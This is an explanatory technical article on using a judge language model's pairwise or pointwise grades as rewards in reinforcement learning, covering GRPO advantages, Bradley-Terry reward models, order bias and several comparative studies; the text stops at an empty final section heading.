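# Pairwise and pointwise grading as ways of getting a reward from a judge model

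## How a judge model's verdict becomes a reward

Pairwise and pointwise grading are two ways for one language model, called the judge, to grade the answers of another, called the policy, which is being trained with reinforcement learning. Each answer receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In pointwise grading, also called absolute or single-answer scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a score. In pairwise grading, it receives two answers to the same prompt and returns either a verdict on which is better or a score for each. The two methods can be compared on how accurately they rank answers, how hard they are to mislead and how good a policy they train, but a result on one of these may not carry over to the others.

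### Tasks that need a judge

Many training runs don't need a judge model. If a maths problem has a known numerical answer, a short program can compare the policy's last line with the answer key and give a reward of 1 or 0. For code, unit tests do the same job. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that it only works where the ground truth is known and a program can check against it.

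That limit applies even in mathematics. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions, which can be written correctly in many ways. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker called math-verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether an answer matched the key, and o3 was right in 94% of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements, this figure is not the checker's overall error rate. The checker's weakness also affected training. A small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 35.2% on five sets of competition problems before training. After training on problems that rules check badly, it averaged 35.7% with math-verify supplying the reward and 43.2% with a 32-billion-parameter judge that was given the reference answers. After training on problems that rules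 check well, the averages were closer, at 39.6% with the checker and 40.9% with the judge.

Unlike those problems, an essay, a piece of advice or an open-ended report has no right answer to check it against, so a person or a model has to read the whole text and judge its quality.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "Write a one-page briefing for a town council on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones." The policy samples several answers, which form the group for that prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled eight per prompt, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

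- Answer A covers the purchase price, the savings on fuel, the cost of chargers at the depot and the loss of range in cold weather, in plain prose.
- Answer B makes nearly the same case equally clearly, but leaves out the chargers.
- Answer C is the longest and most assured of the four, with headings and a confident recommendation. It also claims, wrongly, that cold weather has no effect on range.
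- Answer D is three sentences of generalities.

A pointwise judge marks these in four separate calls and returns, say, 8, 7, 6 and 3 out of ten. Those scores are the rewards. They do not yet tell the algorithm which answers to encourage, because a 6 is a good result in a weak group and a poor one in a strong group. The usual remedy is to measure each answer against its own group. That is the central idea of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced to train its DeepSeek-Math model. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO puts the group's average in that network's place. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

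$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}, \qquad \operatorname{std}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bigl(r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r)\bigr)^2}.$$

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the standard deviation this way, dividing by the group size. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same advantage, with a small constant added to the denominator to keep it away from zero. For the bus briefings, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.5}$, about 1.87, so the advantages are 1.07 for A, 0.53 for B, 0 for C and −1.60 for D.

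The update then works token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Every token of answer A carries A's advantage. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled the answer. The algorithm raises the average, over all tokens and answers, of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\bigr).$$

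When the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective until $\rho_t$ reaches $1+\epsilon$, after which raising it further adds nothing. When the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability, down to $1-\epsilon$. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. After the step, the policy is slightly more likely to write briefings like A and B, and less likely to write ones like D. Answer C scored exactly the mean, so it contributes only through the penalty. The judge then grades the updated policy's answers to the next prompts.

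Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. Scoring all four briefings two points too high therefore does no harm, but scoring only C two points too high distorts the advantages. So even pointwise scores become comparisons within the group when the advantages are calculated from them.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards how far apart the scores in a group are. A group with scores 7, 7, 7 and 8 gives the same advantages as a group with scores 1, 1, 1 and 10: −0.58 three times and 1.73 once. A one-point gap that may be noise in the judge therefore gets the same weight as a nine-point gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the answers barely differ, and mentions a 2025 proposal to drop the division. However,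 without the division, prompts on which nearly every answer fails and a few succeed count for less, and those may be the most useful for training. If all the scores tie, the advantages are zero with or without the division.

### The two protocols defined

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer. A pointwise judge is a function

$$J_{\text{point}}(x, y) \to s,$$

where $s$ is a score. A pairwise judge is a function

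$$J_{\text{pair}}(x, y_a, y_b) \to \{\,a \succ b,\ \ b \succ a,\ \ \text{tie}\,\} \quad\text{or}\quad (s_a, s_b),$$

so it returns either a preference (possibly a tie) or two scores from a single call. Liu and colleagues define the pairwise function as one that outputs the better answer, while Aggarwal and colleagues have the judge reason about the answers jointly and then output a score for each. The two-score version carries more information, because it includes a margin. It is still pairwise grading: briefing B might get a 7 next to A and an 8 next to D, whereas a pointwise judge never has a neighbour in view. The same construction extends to three or more answers in one call, which goes by the name of listwise grading.

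Adding a reference answer does not make pointwise grading pairwise. Aggarwal and colleagues sometimes give the judge a correct solution along with the answer to grade, and they still class this as pointwise because the judge uses the solution as a standard and does not score it.

There is more than one way to read a number off a judge. The simplest is to let it write the score out and parse the text. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the judge's probabilities instead. They prompted it for a rating from 1 to 10, took the probability it gave to each of the ten possible ratings and computed the weighted average

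$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x),$$

which they then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts 20% on a rating of 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8 yields 7.1 before rescaling, where a written verdict would most often be a flat 7. Their pairwise version follows the same idea. It takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the name of the better answer and turns them into a soft preference such as 0.6 to 0.4. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged, because the order of presentation can sway the verdict.

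A pairwise verdict compares two answers, but the advantage formula requires one number for each answer. The most direct conversion is to have the judge compare every pair of answers and score each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above D, and never contradicts that order, the four briefings compare as follows.

| Answer | Pointwise score | Advantage | Share of comparisons won | Advantage |
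|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 7 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 6 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 | −1.60 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The ranking is the same, but the training signal differs. Win counts space the answers evenly, so they don't reflect that D is far worse than the rest, and C goes from neutral to discouraged. Comparing every pair of answers also takes many more calls as the group grows, though several schemes use fewer.

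### Training on pairs and grading by pairs

Much confusion comes from the word "pairwise" doing duty for two different things: the data from which a grader learned, and what the grader receives when it is at work. The scalar reward model is the standard case where these come apart. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a linear layer that outputs a single number. Human annotators look at pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers then fit the model to those choices with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison, under which the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ is

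$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's output, and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r)}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\bigr)\bigr].$$

If the model gives both answers the same number, the loss on that pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer two units higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores it two units lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Although the model is trained on pairs, the finished model is a pointwise grader, because it takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also classifies scalar reward models as pointwise.

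Liu and colleagues observe that the loss on pairs constrains only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the loss. A reward of 3.1 for the bus briefing and 2.4 for a poem therefore need not mean that the briefing was better. This is harmless in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant shared by the answers to one prompt.

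A generative reward model is a judge trained to write out a verdict, usually after some reasoning. It has no numeric output layer, so the training system extracts the reward from the text. (Liu and colleagues also describe hybrids that write a critique first and then produce a number from a separate output layer.) Generative reward models can be pairwise or pointwise, and here again the training data does not determine the form. Song and colleagues built a pointwise one from about 21,000 human preference pairs. For each pair, their model writes several critiques of the chosen answer and several of the rejected answer, each ending in a score, without ever seeing the two answers together. In one variant of the method, a critique of the chosen answer earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's scores that are lower than its own, and a critique of the rejected answer earns the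 share of the chosen answer's scores that are higher than its own.

Labels on single answers also work for training a judge. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their pointwise judge on 18,774 examples in which a stronger model had marked individual answers correct or incorrect, and rewarded the judge when its score matched the label.

### Early uses of both formats

According to Lee and colleagues, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was the first project to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers gave a language model a conversation, a written principle and two candidate replies labelled (A) and (B), and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as a preference label. They trained a preference model on the resulting data and used its output as the reward. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness. The language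 model compared replies in pairs before reinforcement learning began, and the preference model then scored each reply on its own during reinforcement learning.

The names and descriptions of the two formats owe much to work that aimed to rank chatbots, not train them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks a winner or declares a tie, and single-answer grading. It also noted that pairwise comparison becomes unmanageable as the number of contestants grows, and that single-answer grading may miss differences between two particular answers. LMSYS, the research group behind the benchmark, reported in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other, and that its single-answer grades also ranked models well. Ranking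 chatbots requires less accuracy from a judge than training does, though, because an average over many questions can be right even when many of the individual grades are wrong, and a training step uses the individual grades.

Later in 2023 Lee and colleagues tried both pairwise and pointwise feedback in training. In their main method, a judge labelled pairs, a scalar reward model learned from the labels, and the reward model provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 71% of the time over those of a baseline that had supervised fine-tuning on summaries but no reinforcement learning. A policy trained on human labels was preferred to the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Their alternative, direct-RLAIF, dropped the reward model and used the judge's 1-to-10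 rating as the reward. When both methods used the same small judge, evaluators preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries to the main method's 60% of the time.

Both arms of the experiment used pointwise rewards during reinforcement learning, so that 60% doesn't show that pointwise grading beats pairwise grading. In one arm the rewards came from the judge itself, and in the other they came from a reward model of the same size trained on the judge's pairwise labels. Such a reward model also learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can become stale as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues gave avoiding this staleness as one reason for scoring directly.

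## Why comparison separates close answers better

A judge that rates one answer at a time, as in direct-RLAIF, has to set a new standard for what separates a 6 from an 8 in every call, and that standard may change between calls. It might require figures for the cost of the buses when grading briefing A but only a clear recommendation when grading briefing B, which makes it easier for B to score well. If the judge reads both briefings in the same call, any requirement for cost figures applies to both.

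*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prompted its pointwise judge to write down its criteria, describe an ideal response to the question and compare the answer with that ideal before giving a score. The ideal can differ between calls, so two answers to the same question may be scored against different standards. Switching off random sampling makes the judge return the same score whenever it receives the same answer, but a different answer changes the input and may still lead to different criteria.

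### A worked illustration

How much this matters depends on how far the standard moves compared with how far apart the answers are. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of three parts:

$$s_i = q_i + c_i + e_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's true quality, $c_i$ is the shift in the judge's standard during that call (positive when the judge is lenient), and $e_i$ is the judge's error in reading that particular answer. Let the shifts and the errors be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$. For two answers,

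$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (c_A - c_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

With separate calls, all three brackets matter. A comparison takes place in one call, so $c_A = c_B$ and the middle bracket vanishes. Writing $d$ for the true gap $q_A - q_B$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the chances of ranking the pair correctly are

$$P_{\text{point}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right).$$

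Suppose the quality gap between two answers is 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for the judge's error on each answer and 1 for the shift between calls. Scoring the answers in separate calls ranks them correctly with probability $\Phi(0.5/1.58)$, about 62%. Comparing them in one call ranks them correctly with probability $\Phi(0.5/0.71)$, about 76%. The probabilities for other gaps are below.

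| True gap | Two separate scores | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 76% |
| 1 | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% |

Comparison has its largest advantage over separate scoring when the gap between the answers is about 1, which is also the size of the shift. Separate scores are nearly always right when the answers are much further apart, and neither protocol does much better than chance when they are almost identical.

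It is tempting to think that GRPO already deals with the shift, since it subtracts the group mean from every reward. Written out, the subtraction gives

$$s_i - \bar{s} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (c_i - \bar{c}) + (e_i - \bar{e}),$$

where the bars are averages over the group. If every call had the same shift, $c_i - \bar{c}$ would be zero. With a fresh shift in each call, that term keeps a variance of $(1 - 1/G)\,\tau^2$, or 87.5% of the original in a group of eight. Suppose A deserves 7.5 and B deserves 7.0, but A meets a strict call (−0.6) and B a lenient one (+0.4). They score 6.9 and 7.4. Subtracting the same mean from both leaves B half a point ahead, and dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse the order either. The 62% stays at 62%.

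Averaging pointwise scores helps, but it takes more judge calls. If the judge scores each answer $n$ times, with a fresh shift and a fresh error each time, the variance of the difference between the averages falls to $2(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)/n$. In this example, $n$ has to be 5 to match a single comparison, which means ten pointwise calls instead of one pairwise call. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judge repeats in every call.

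The model favors comparison by assuming that the judge reads each answer as accurately with another beside it as it does alone. In practice, the second answer can introduce errors through order effects or by making a distractor feature stand out. If those errors add more than $2\tau^2$ to the variance of the difference, which has to be tested empirically, comparison loses its advantage.

### Judges that grade two answers in one call

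In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested eight off-the-shelf judges in both formats on 1,766 held-out pairs of answers. Their dataset covers 47 language varieties, and people graded each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone, to capture how close it came to what a native speaker would write. In the pointwise format, the judge graded one answer using a five-point rubric. In the pairwise format, it saw two answers to the same prompt and graded both. The researchers inferred a win, loss or tie from the two grades, without asking the judge for a preference, and checked whether the human grades implied the same result.

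All eight judges did better when they compared both answers. GPT-4.1 rose from 41.7% to 59.2%, and OpenAI's o3, the best pointwise judge, rose from 45.1% to 58.7%. Gains ranged from about 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B to about 18 for Llama-3.3-70B.

In another condition, the pointwise judge received three graded examples (one low, one middling and one high) instead of a second answer. The examples brought its grades closer to the human ones, but preference accuracy changed by only −2.8 to +3.0 points. This roughly fits the shifting-standard account if the examples correct a judge that is too generous or too harsh overall, but its standard still moves between calls. Adding the detailed rubric to bare grade labels raised pointwise preference accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and pairwise accuracy by about 1 point. A written standard seems to provide some of the same help as a second answer, although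 the rubrics in *MENLO* fell far short of closing the gap between pointwise and pairwise accuracy.

The grades themselves also improved in the pairwise condition, by 6 to 12 points on macro-F1, a measure of how well the judge's grades match the human grades, averaged over the five grade levels. Cancellation cannot explain this, because in the model above a shared shift cancels from the difference between two scores but leaves each score as far off as before. The second answer may also give the judge a better idea of what answers to that prompt usually look like, which would make its standard more consistent.

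Two features of the test probably each account for some of the 10 to 18 points. The human annotators in *MENLO* also saw the two answers side by side when they graded them, so the pairwise judge worked under the same conditions as the people it had to match. And a pointwise judge has only five grades to choose from, so it will often give both answers the same grade, which counts as an error unless the human grades tie as well.

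### Pairwise and pointwise judges from one training recipe

*MENLO* compared the two formats using judges trained for neither, whereas *J1* trained judges for each. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues generated about 22,000 pairs of answers, constructed so that one answer was better. The worse answer responded to a corrupted version of the prompt for 17,000 prompts from real users, and was wrong for 5,000 maths problems. They then used GRPO to train Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The pairwise judge received a reward of 1 for naming the better answer. The pointwise judge scored the two answers in separate calls, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and received a reward of 1 if the better answer scored higher.

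The researchers report that the pointwise judges did better on their strictest measure, which requires a pairwise judge to be right in both orders of presentation. The pairwise judges were usually more accurate on a single call. Averaging a pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders gives it half credit when its verdict changes with the order, while a pointwise judge gets no credit for a tie. The last column below also gives ties half credit, as if they were broken at random. The averages and the half-credit figures are calculated from the published results.

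| Benchmark and judge size | Pairwise, average of both orders | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pointwise, ties count as wrong | Pointwise ties | Pointwise, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 58.8% | 39.1% | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 72.6% | 61.2% | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 57.3% | 42.0% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 70.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

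Most of the difference disappears once ties and flips are treated the same way for both protocols. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs, the pairwise judges lead by less than a point. On JudgeBench, each protocol scores higher at one model size, and with only 350 pairs, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. These results support comparison much less strongly than those in *MENLO*.

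The kind of pair may explain the contrast. PPE Correctness draws its answers from benchmarks in maths, science, coding and instruction following, where a program or an answer key can establish which one is right. A judge that can solve the problem itself can grade each answer against its own solution, which shouldn't change much between calls. PPE Preference, from the same benchmark suite, uses people's votes between chatbot answers. There the 70B pairwise judge agreed with the votes 66.3% of the time, and the 70B pointwise judge 50.6%. At 8B the figures were 60.3% and 54.9%.

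Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues also sampled each judge 32 times, averaging the pointwise judge's scores and taking a vote over the pairwise judge's verdicts. If much of the pointwise judge's error varies from call to call, resampling should help it more, and it did. On PPE Preference, the 70B pointwise judge rose from 50.6% to 65.1%, and the pairwise judge from 66.3% to 67.0%. On PPE Correctness, the pointwise judge rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, overtaking the pairwise judge, which rose from 72.9% to 73.7%. Some of the pointwise judge's gain comes from the fact that averages of 32 scores seldom tie. Half credit for ties would already lift its single-sample result from 65.0% to 71.9%, which leaves about three points for steadier scores. Both judges levelled off near 74%, which suggests that they share errors that resampling doesn't remove.

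When the 8B pairwise judge was trained to write out a score for each answer, the gap between the better and the worse answer was larger than with the pointwise judge. The researchers attribute this to the direct contrast between the answers. A wider gap doesn't make the ranking more accurate, though, and on PPE Correctness this variant was only half a point better than the one that gave only a verdict. A single model can also be trained for both kinds of grading, and the ICLR 2026 version of *J1* adds a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pointwise and pairwise grading together.

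### Scores that contradict comparisons

If separate scores were only a noisier version of comparisons, the two protocols would mostly agree on pairs with a clear winner and disagree at random on close ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) measured the disagreement for both people and a model. The researchers sampled five answers per instruction from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and, independently of those ratings, compared the answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into a win, a loss or a tie and checked whether it matched the direct comparison. Adding up the cells of their results gives this breakdown.

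| Ratings and direct comparison | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie under one protocol only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements, which occurred on nearly 60% of pairs, therefore involved ties. Reversals were much rarer overall, but when both protocols named a winner, they named different ones 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% of the time for people. All the answers came from one model, so many pairs must have been close in quality, and Bansal and colleagues found that the inconsistent pairs were closer than the consistent ones.

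The results so far fit the noise account, but some of the disagreement seems systematic. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Averaging would not reconcile the two judgments, because the annotators were weighing different things.

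A second experiment gives similar evidence. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. They measured how often the picks beat answers from OpenAI's DaVinci-003. When people compared the answers directly, the comparison-trained model's picks had a win rate 11.2 points higher than a random Alpaca answer, while the ratings-trained model's picks gained 5.3 points. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. With 553 test instructions, that last difference is too small to show that training on ratings worked better, but the large advantage of comparisons had disappeared. How people label the answers can therefore affect which judge looks more accurate. The votes in PPE Preference are comparisons, which may favour a judge that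 also compares.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' scores agree with their own comparisons. They collected 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks and had each judge score the answers from 1 to 5 and compare each pair in both orders. They counted a conflict if the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or if two answers with equal scores did not tie. The conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o, 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. These rates are well below those in *Peering Through Preferences*, perhaps because Wang and colleagues balanced their set across all the score levels, which would include many pairs with scores that are far apart.

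Part of the conflict comes from rounding. On a five-point scale, a good answer and a slightly better one may both get a 4, even if the judge can tell them apart in a comparison. Wang and colleagues had the judges use a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, much as Lee, Phatale and colleagues had done with ratings from 1 to 10. Conflicts fell by about a third for Llama-3.1-70B, to 14.9%, and by about a fifth for GPT-4o, to 22.6%.

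A conflict between verdicts isn't enough to tell which one was wrong, and comparisons can also contradict one another. GPT-4o's comparisons were inconsistent in 11.7% of sets of four answers, mostly because of ties. For example, it might call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C.

### What the theory of pairwise losses covers

Mathematical work on when pairs help also exists, but it addresses a related but different question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that already has a numerical reward for every answer and must fit a reward model to those rewards. Its results concern the loss used in that training, not whether a judge should read one answer or two.

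In their setting, the expected reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r^*(x, y) = f^*(x, y) + b^*(x),$$

where the model can represent $f^*$, but may not be able to represent $b^*$, a disturbance that is the same for every answer to the prompt. A pointwise loss fits the rewards themselves. A pairwise loss fits the differences between rewards for the same prompt, and $b^*(x)$ drops out of those differences.

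In the worked illustration, the term that cancels is $b^*(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, so subtracting a group mean would also remove it. Here, the term that cancels is the shift $c_i$, which is specific to each call and cancels when the judge reads both answers in the same call. Two scores from separate calls contain different shifts, and subtracting one score from the other adds the variances of those shifts. Training a reward model on differences between pointwise scores therefore can't recover what the judge would have gained by reading both answers at once.

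Even for losses, pairs are better only under some conditions. When the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate functions, Lee, Kim and colleagues prove an error bound for the pairwise loss that does not depend on the disturbance, while their bound for the pointwise loss keeps a term that more data does not shrink. For linear models, neither loss is better in every case. Taking differences removes the bias that $b^*$ causes, but it also discards the absolute level of the rewards, which can be informative, so the estimates may vary more.

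They showed the trade-off on synthetic data in which most actions sampled for a context had the same true value, so few pairs were informative. Without a disturbance, the pointwise loss led to better choices in every trial at every non-zero rate of informative samples they tested. When they held informative samples at 2% and increased the disturbance, the pairwise loss began to lead to better choices. They then fitted linear scorers to a language model's internal representations of its own answers, using rewards from three existing reward models. Once each training prompt had at least 64 labelled answers, scorers trained with the pairwise loss picked better answers for all three reward models than those trained with the pointwise loss. At 512 labelled answers per prompt, the pairwise loss reduced the average shortfall from the best available reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

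## Order effects in pairwise grading

An order effect can make a judge prefer whichever of two answers comes first, so that swapping them reverses the verdict. When the verdict is used as a reward, this error becomes part of the policy's training signal.

### A bonus for the first slot

Suppose the verdict depends on the quality gap $d$ by which A is better than B, and on a bonus $b$ that the judge gives to whichever answer comes first. With the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model,

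$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(d + b), \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(d - b).$$

In an invented example, answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.8. Without the bonus, A would win with probability 0.62. With it, A wins with probability 0.79 when it comes first and 0.43 when it comes second, so the judge favors the worse answer when that answer comes first.

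The average of 0.79 and 0.43 is 0.61, so averaging the probabilities almost removes the bias. Averaging the log-odds (1.3 and −0.3) removes it entirely. Averaging the probabilities works less well when the bonus is larger. With $b = 3$, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.08, and their average of 0.52 retains very little of the preference for A.

Many training systems read only the written verdict. A judge that always writes its more probable verdict picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first. These verdicts contradict each other, so the system records a tie and loses the judge's preference for A. If the judge instead samples from its verdict probabilities, it picks A both times in 33% of cases and B both times in 12%, and the verdicts contradict each other in the other 54%.

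### Three ways to choose the order

Suppose the judge compares each sampled answer with one fixed answer, called an anchor, and the reward is the probability that the sampled answer wins. With a bonus of 0.8, the rewards are as follows.

| Gap to the anchor | No bonus | Sampled answer always first | Sampled answer always second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
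| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Always putting the sampled answer first, as the baseline in one of the training experiments described later does, gives every answer in the group the same boost. This doesn't change their ranking, but it squeezes the rewards of answers that match or beat the anchor together near 1. As the gap between answer and anchor goes from 0 to 2, the reward rises by 0.25 instead of 0.38. Differences in reward between answers worse than the anchor grow slightly. As the policy improves, more of its answers match or beat the anchor, so the compression gets worse.

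GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly restores compressed differences, but it also magnifies any noise in the judge's probabilities. Less can be restored when the reward comes from written verdicts. With the position bonus, a judge that always writes its more likely verdict gives a win to any answer less than 0.8 worse than the anchor. If the judge samples its verdicts, and a group has four answers level with the anchor and four that are better by 1, all eight win in 12% of groups, compared with 2% without the bonus. Those groups give no training signal because every answer gets the same reward.

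A fixed order can do more harm when the answers in a group compete with one another. Suppose the judge compares every pair among four equally good answers, and the answer sampled earlier always goes first. The expected shares of comparisons won are 0.69, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.31, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The four bus briefings received the same advantages for a clean ranking from A to D. A smaller bias toward the first answer would also give these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bias.

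Choosing the order by coin toss for each comparison turns the judge's bias toward the first answer into noise. An answer with a gap of 0.5 to the anchor scores 0.79 if it goes first and 0.43 if it goes second, while one with a gap of 0 scores 0.69 or 0.31. The worse answer scores higher when it is placed before the anchor and the better one is placed after it, which happens a quarter of the time. These errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, so they tend to average out over many training steps.

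Order effects can still cancel the benefit of comparing answers. In the earlier illustration, where the answers are half a point apart, suppose the judge adds 0.95 points to whichever answer comes first, and the order is random. The accuracy of one comparison would fall from 76% to 62%, the same as for scoring the two answers separately.

Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of judge calls and cancels the judge's bias towards either slot. If the reward is a probability, this loses little resolution unless the bonus a response gets from its slot is large. If the judge gives written verdicts and always picks the likelier winner, the result is a tie whenever the gap between the two responses is smaller than that bonus. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a study of judges' preferences for particular model families, where using both orders removes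 the slot bias but also weakens the preference that the researchers are trying to measure.

### How often judges change their verdicts

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how often 17 judges changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. They used MT-Bench, which uses human preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

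| Judge | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Mean of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found rates between 25% and 50%. The best judges here did much better with reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum, so the table doesn't show how they perform when they reason at length. Repeating a call in the same order can't replace swapping the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and was also the judge most biased towards one slot.

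A low rate on these benchmarks may not carry over to other material. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare machine-learning research designs with versions containing a planted flaw, and Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects. In the order where it chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, so it wasn't simply missing the flaws. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct mathematical proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. If every pair had the same quality gap, those accuracies would correspond to a gap of $d = 1.28$ and a first-position bonus of $b = 0.45$ in the logistic model. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in theorem proving, scored 94.9% and 9.8%, which would correspond to $d = 0.35$ and $b = 2.57$.

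A judge can also favor the answer shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position term to three judges comparing summaries and found a strong preference for the second slot in Claude Haiku 4.5, a moderate one in GPT-4o-mini and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Random sampling can also change a judge's verdict when the order is swapped. With a gap of 0.5 and no bonus, a judge that samples its verdicts would contradict itself in 47% of pairs. *Who Judges Matters* points out that such noise can't push the rate above 50% if it affects both slots equally. The judge Gemma reached 78.8%, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the answers and chooses the same slot about 88% of the time. Long answers may lead to more contradictions. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset.

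### Reasoning before the verdict

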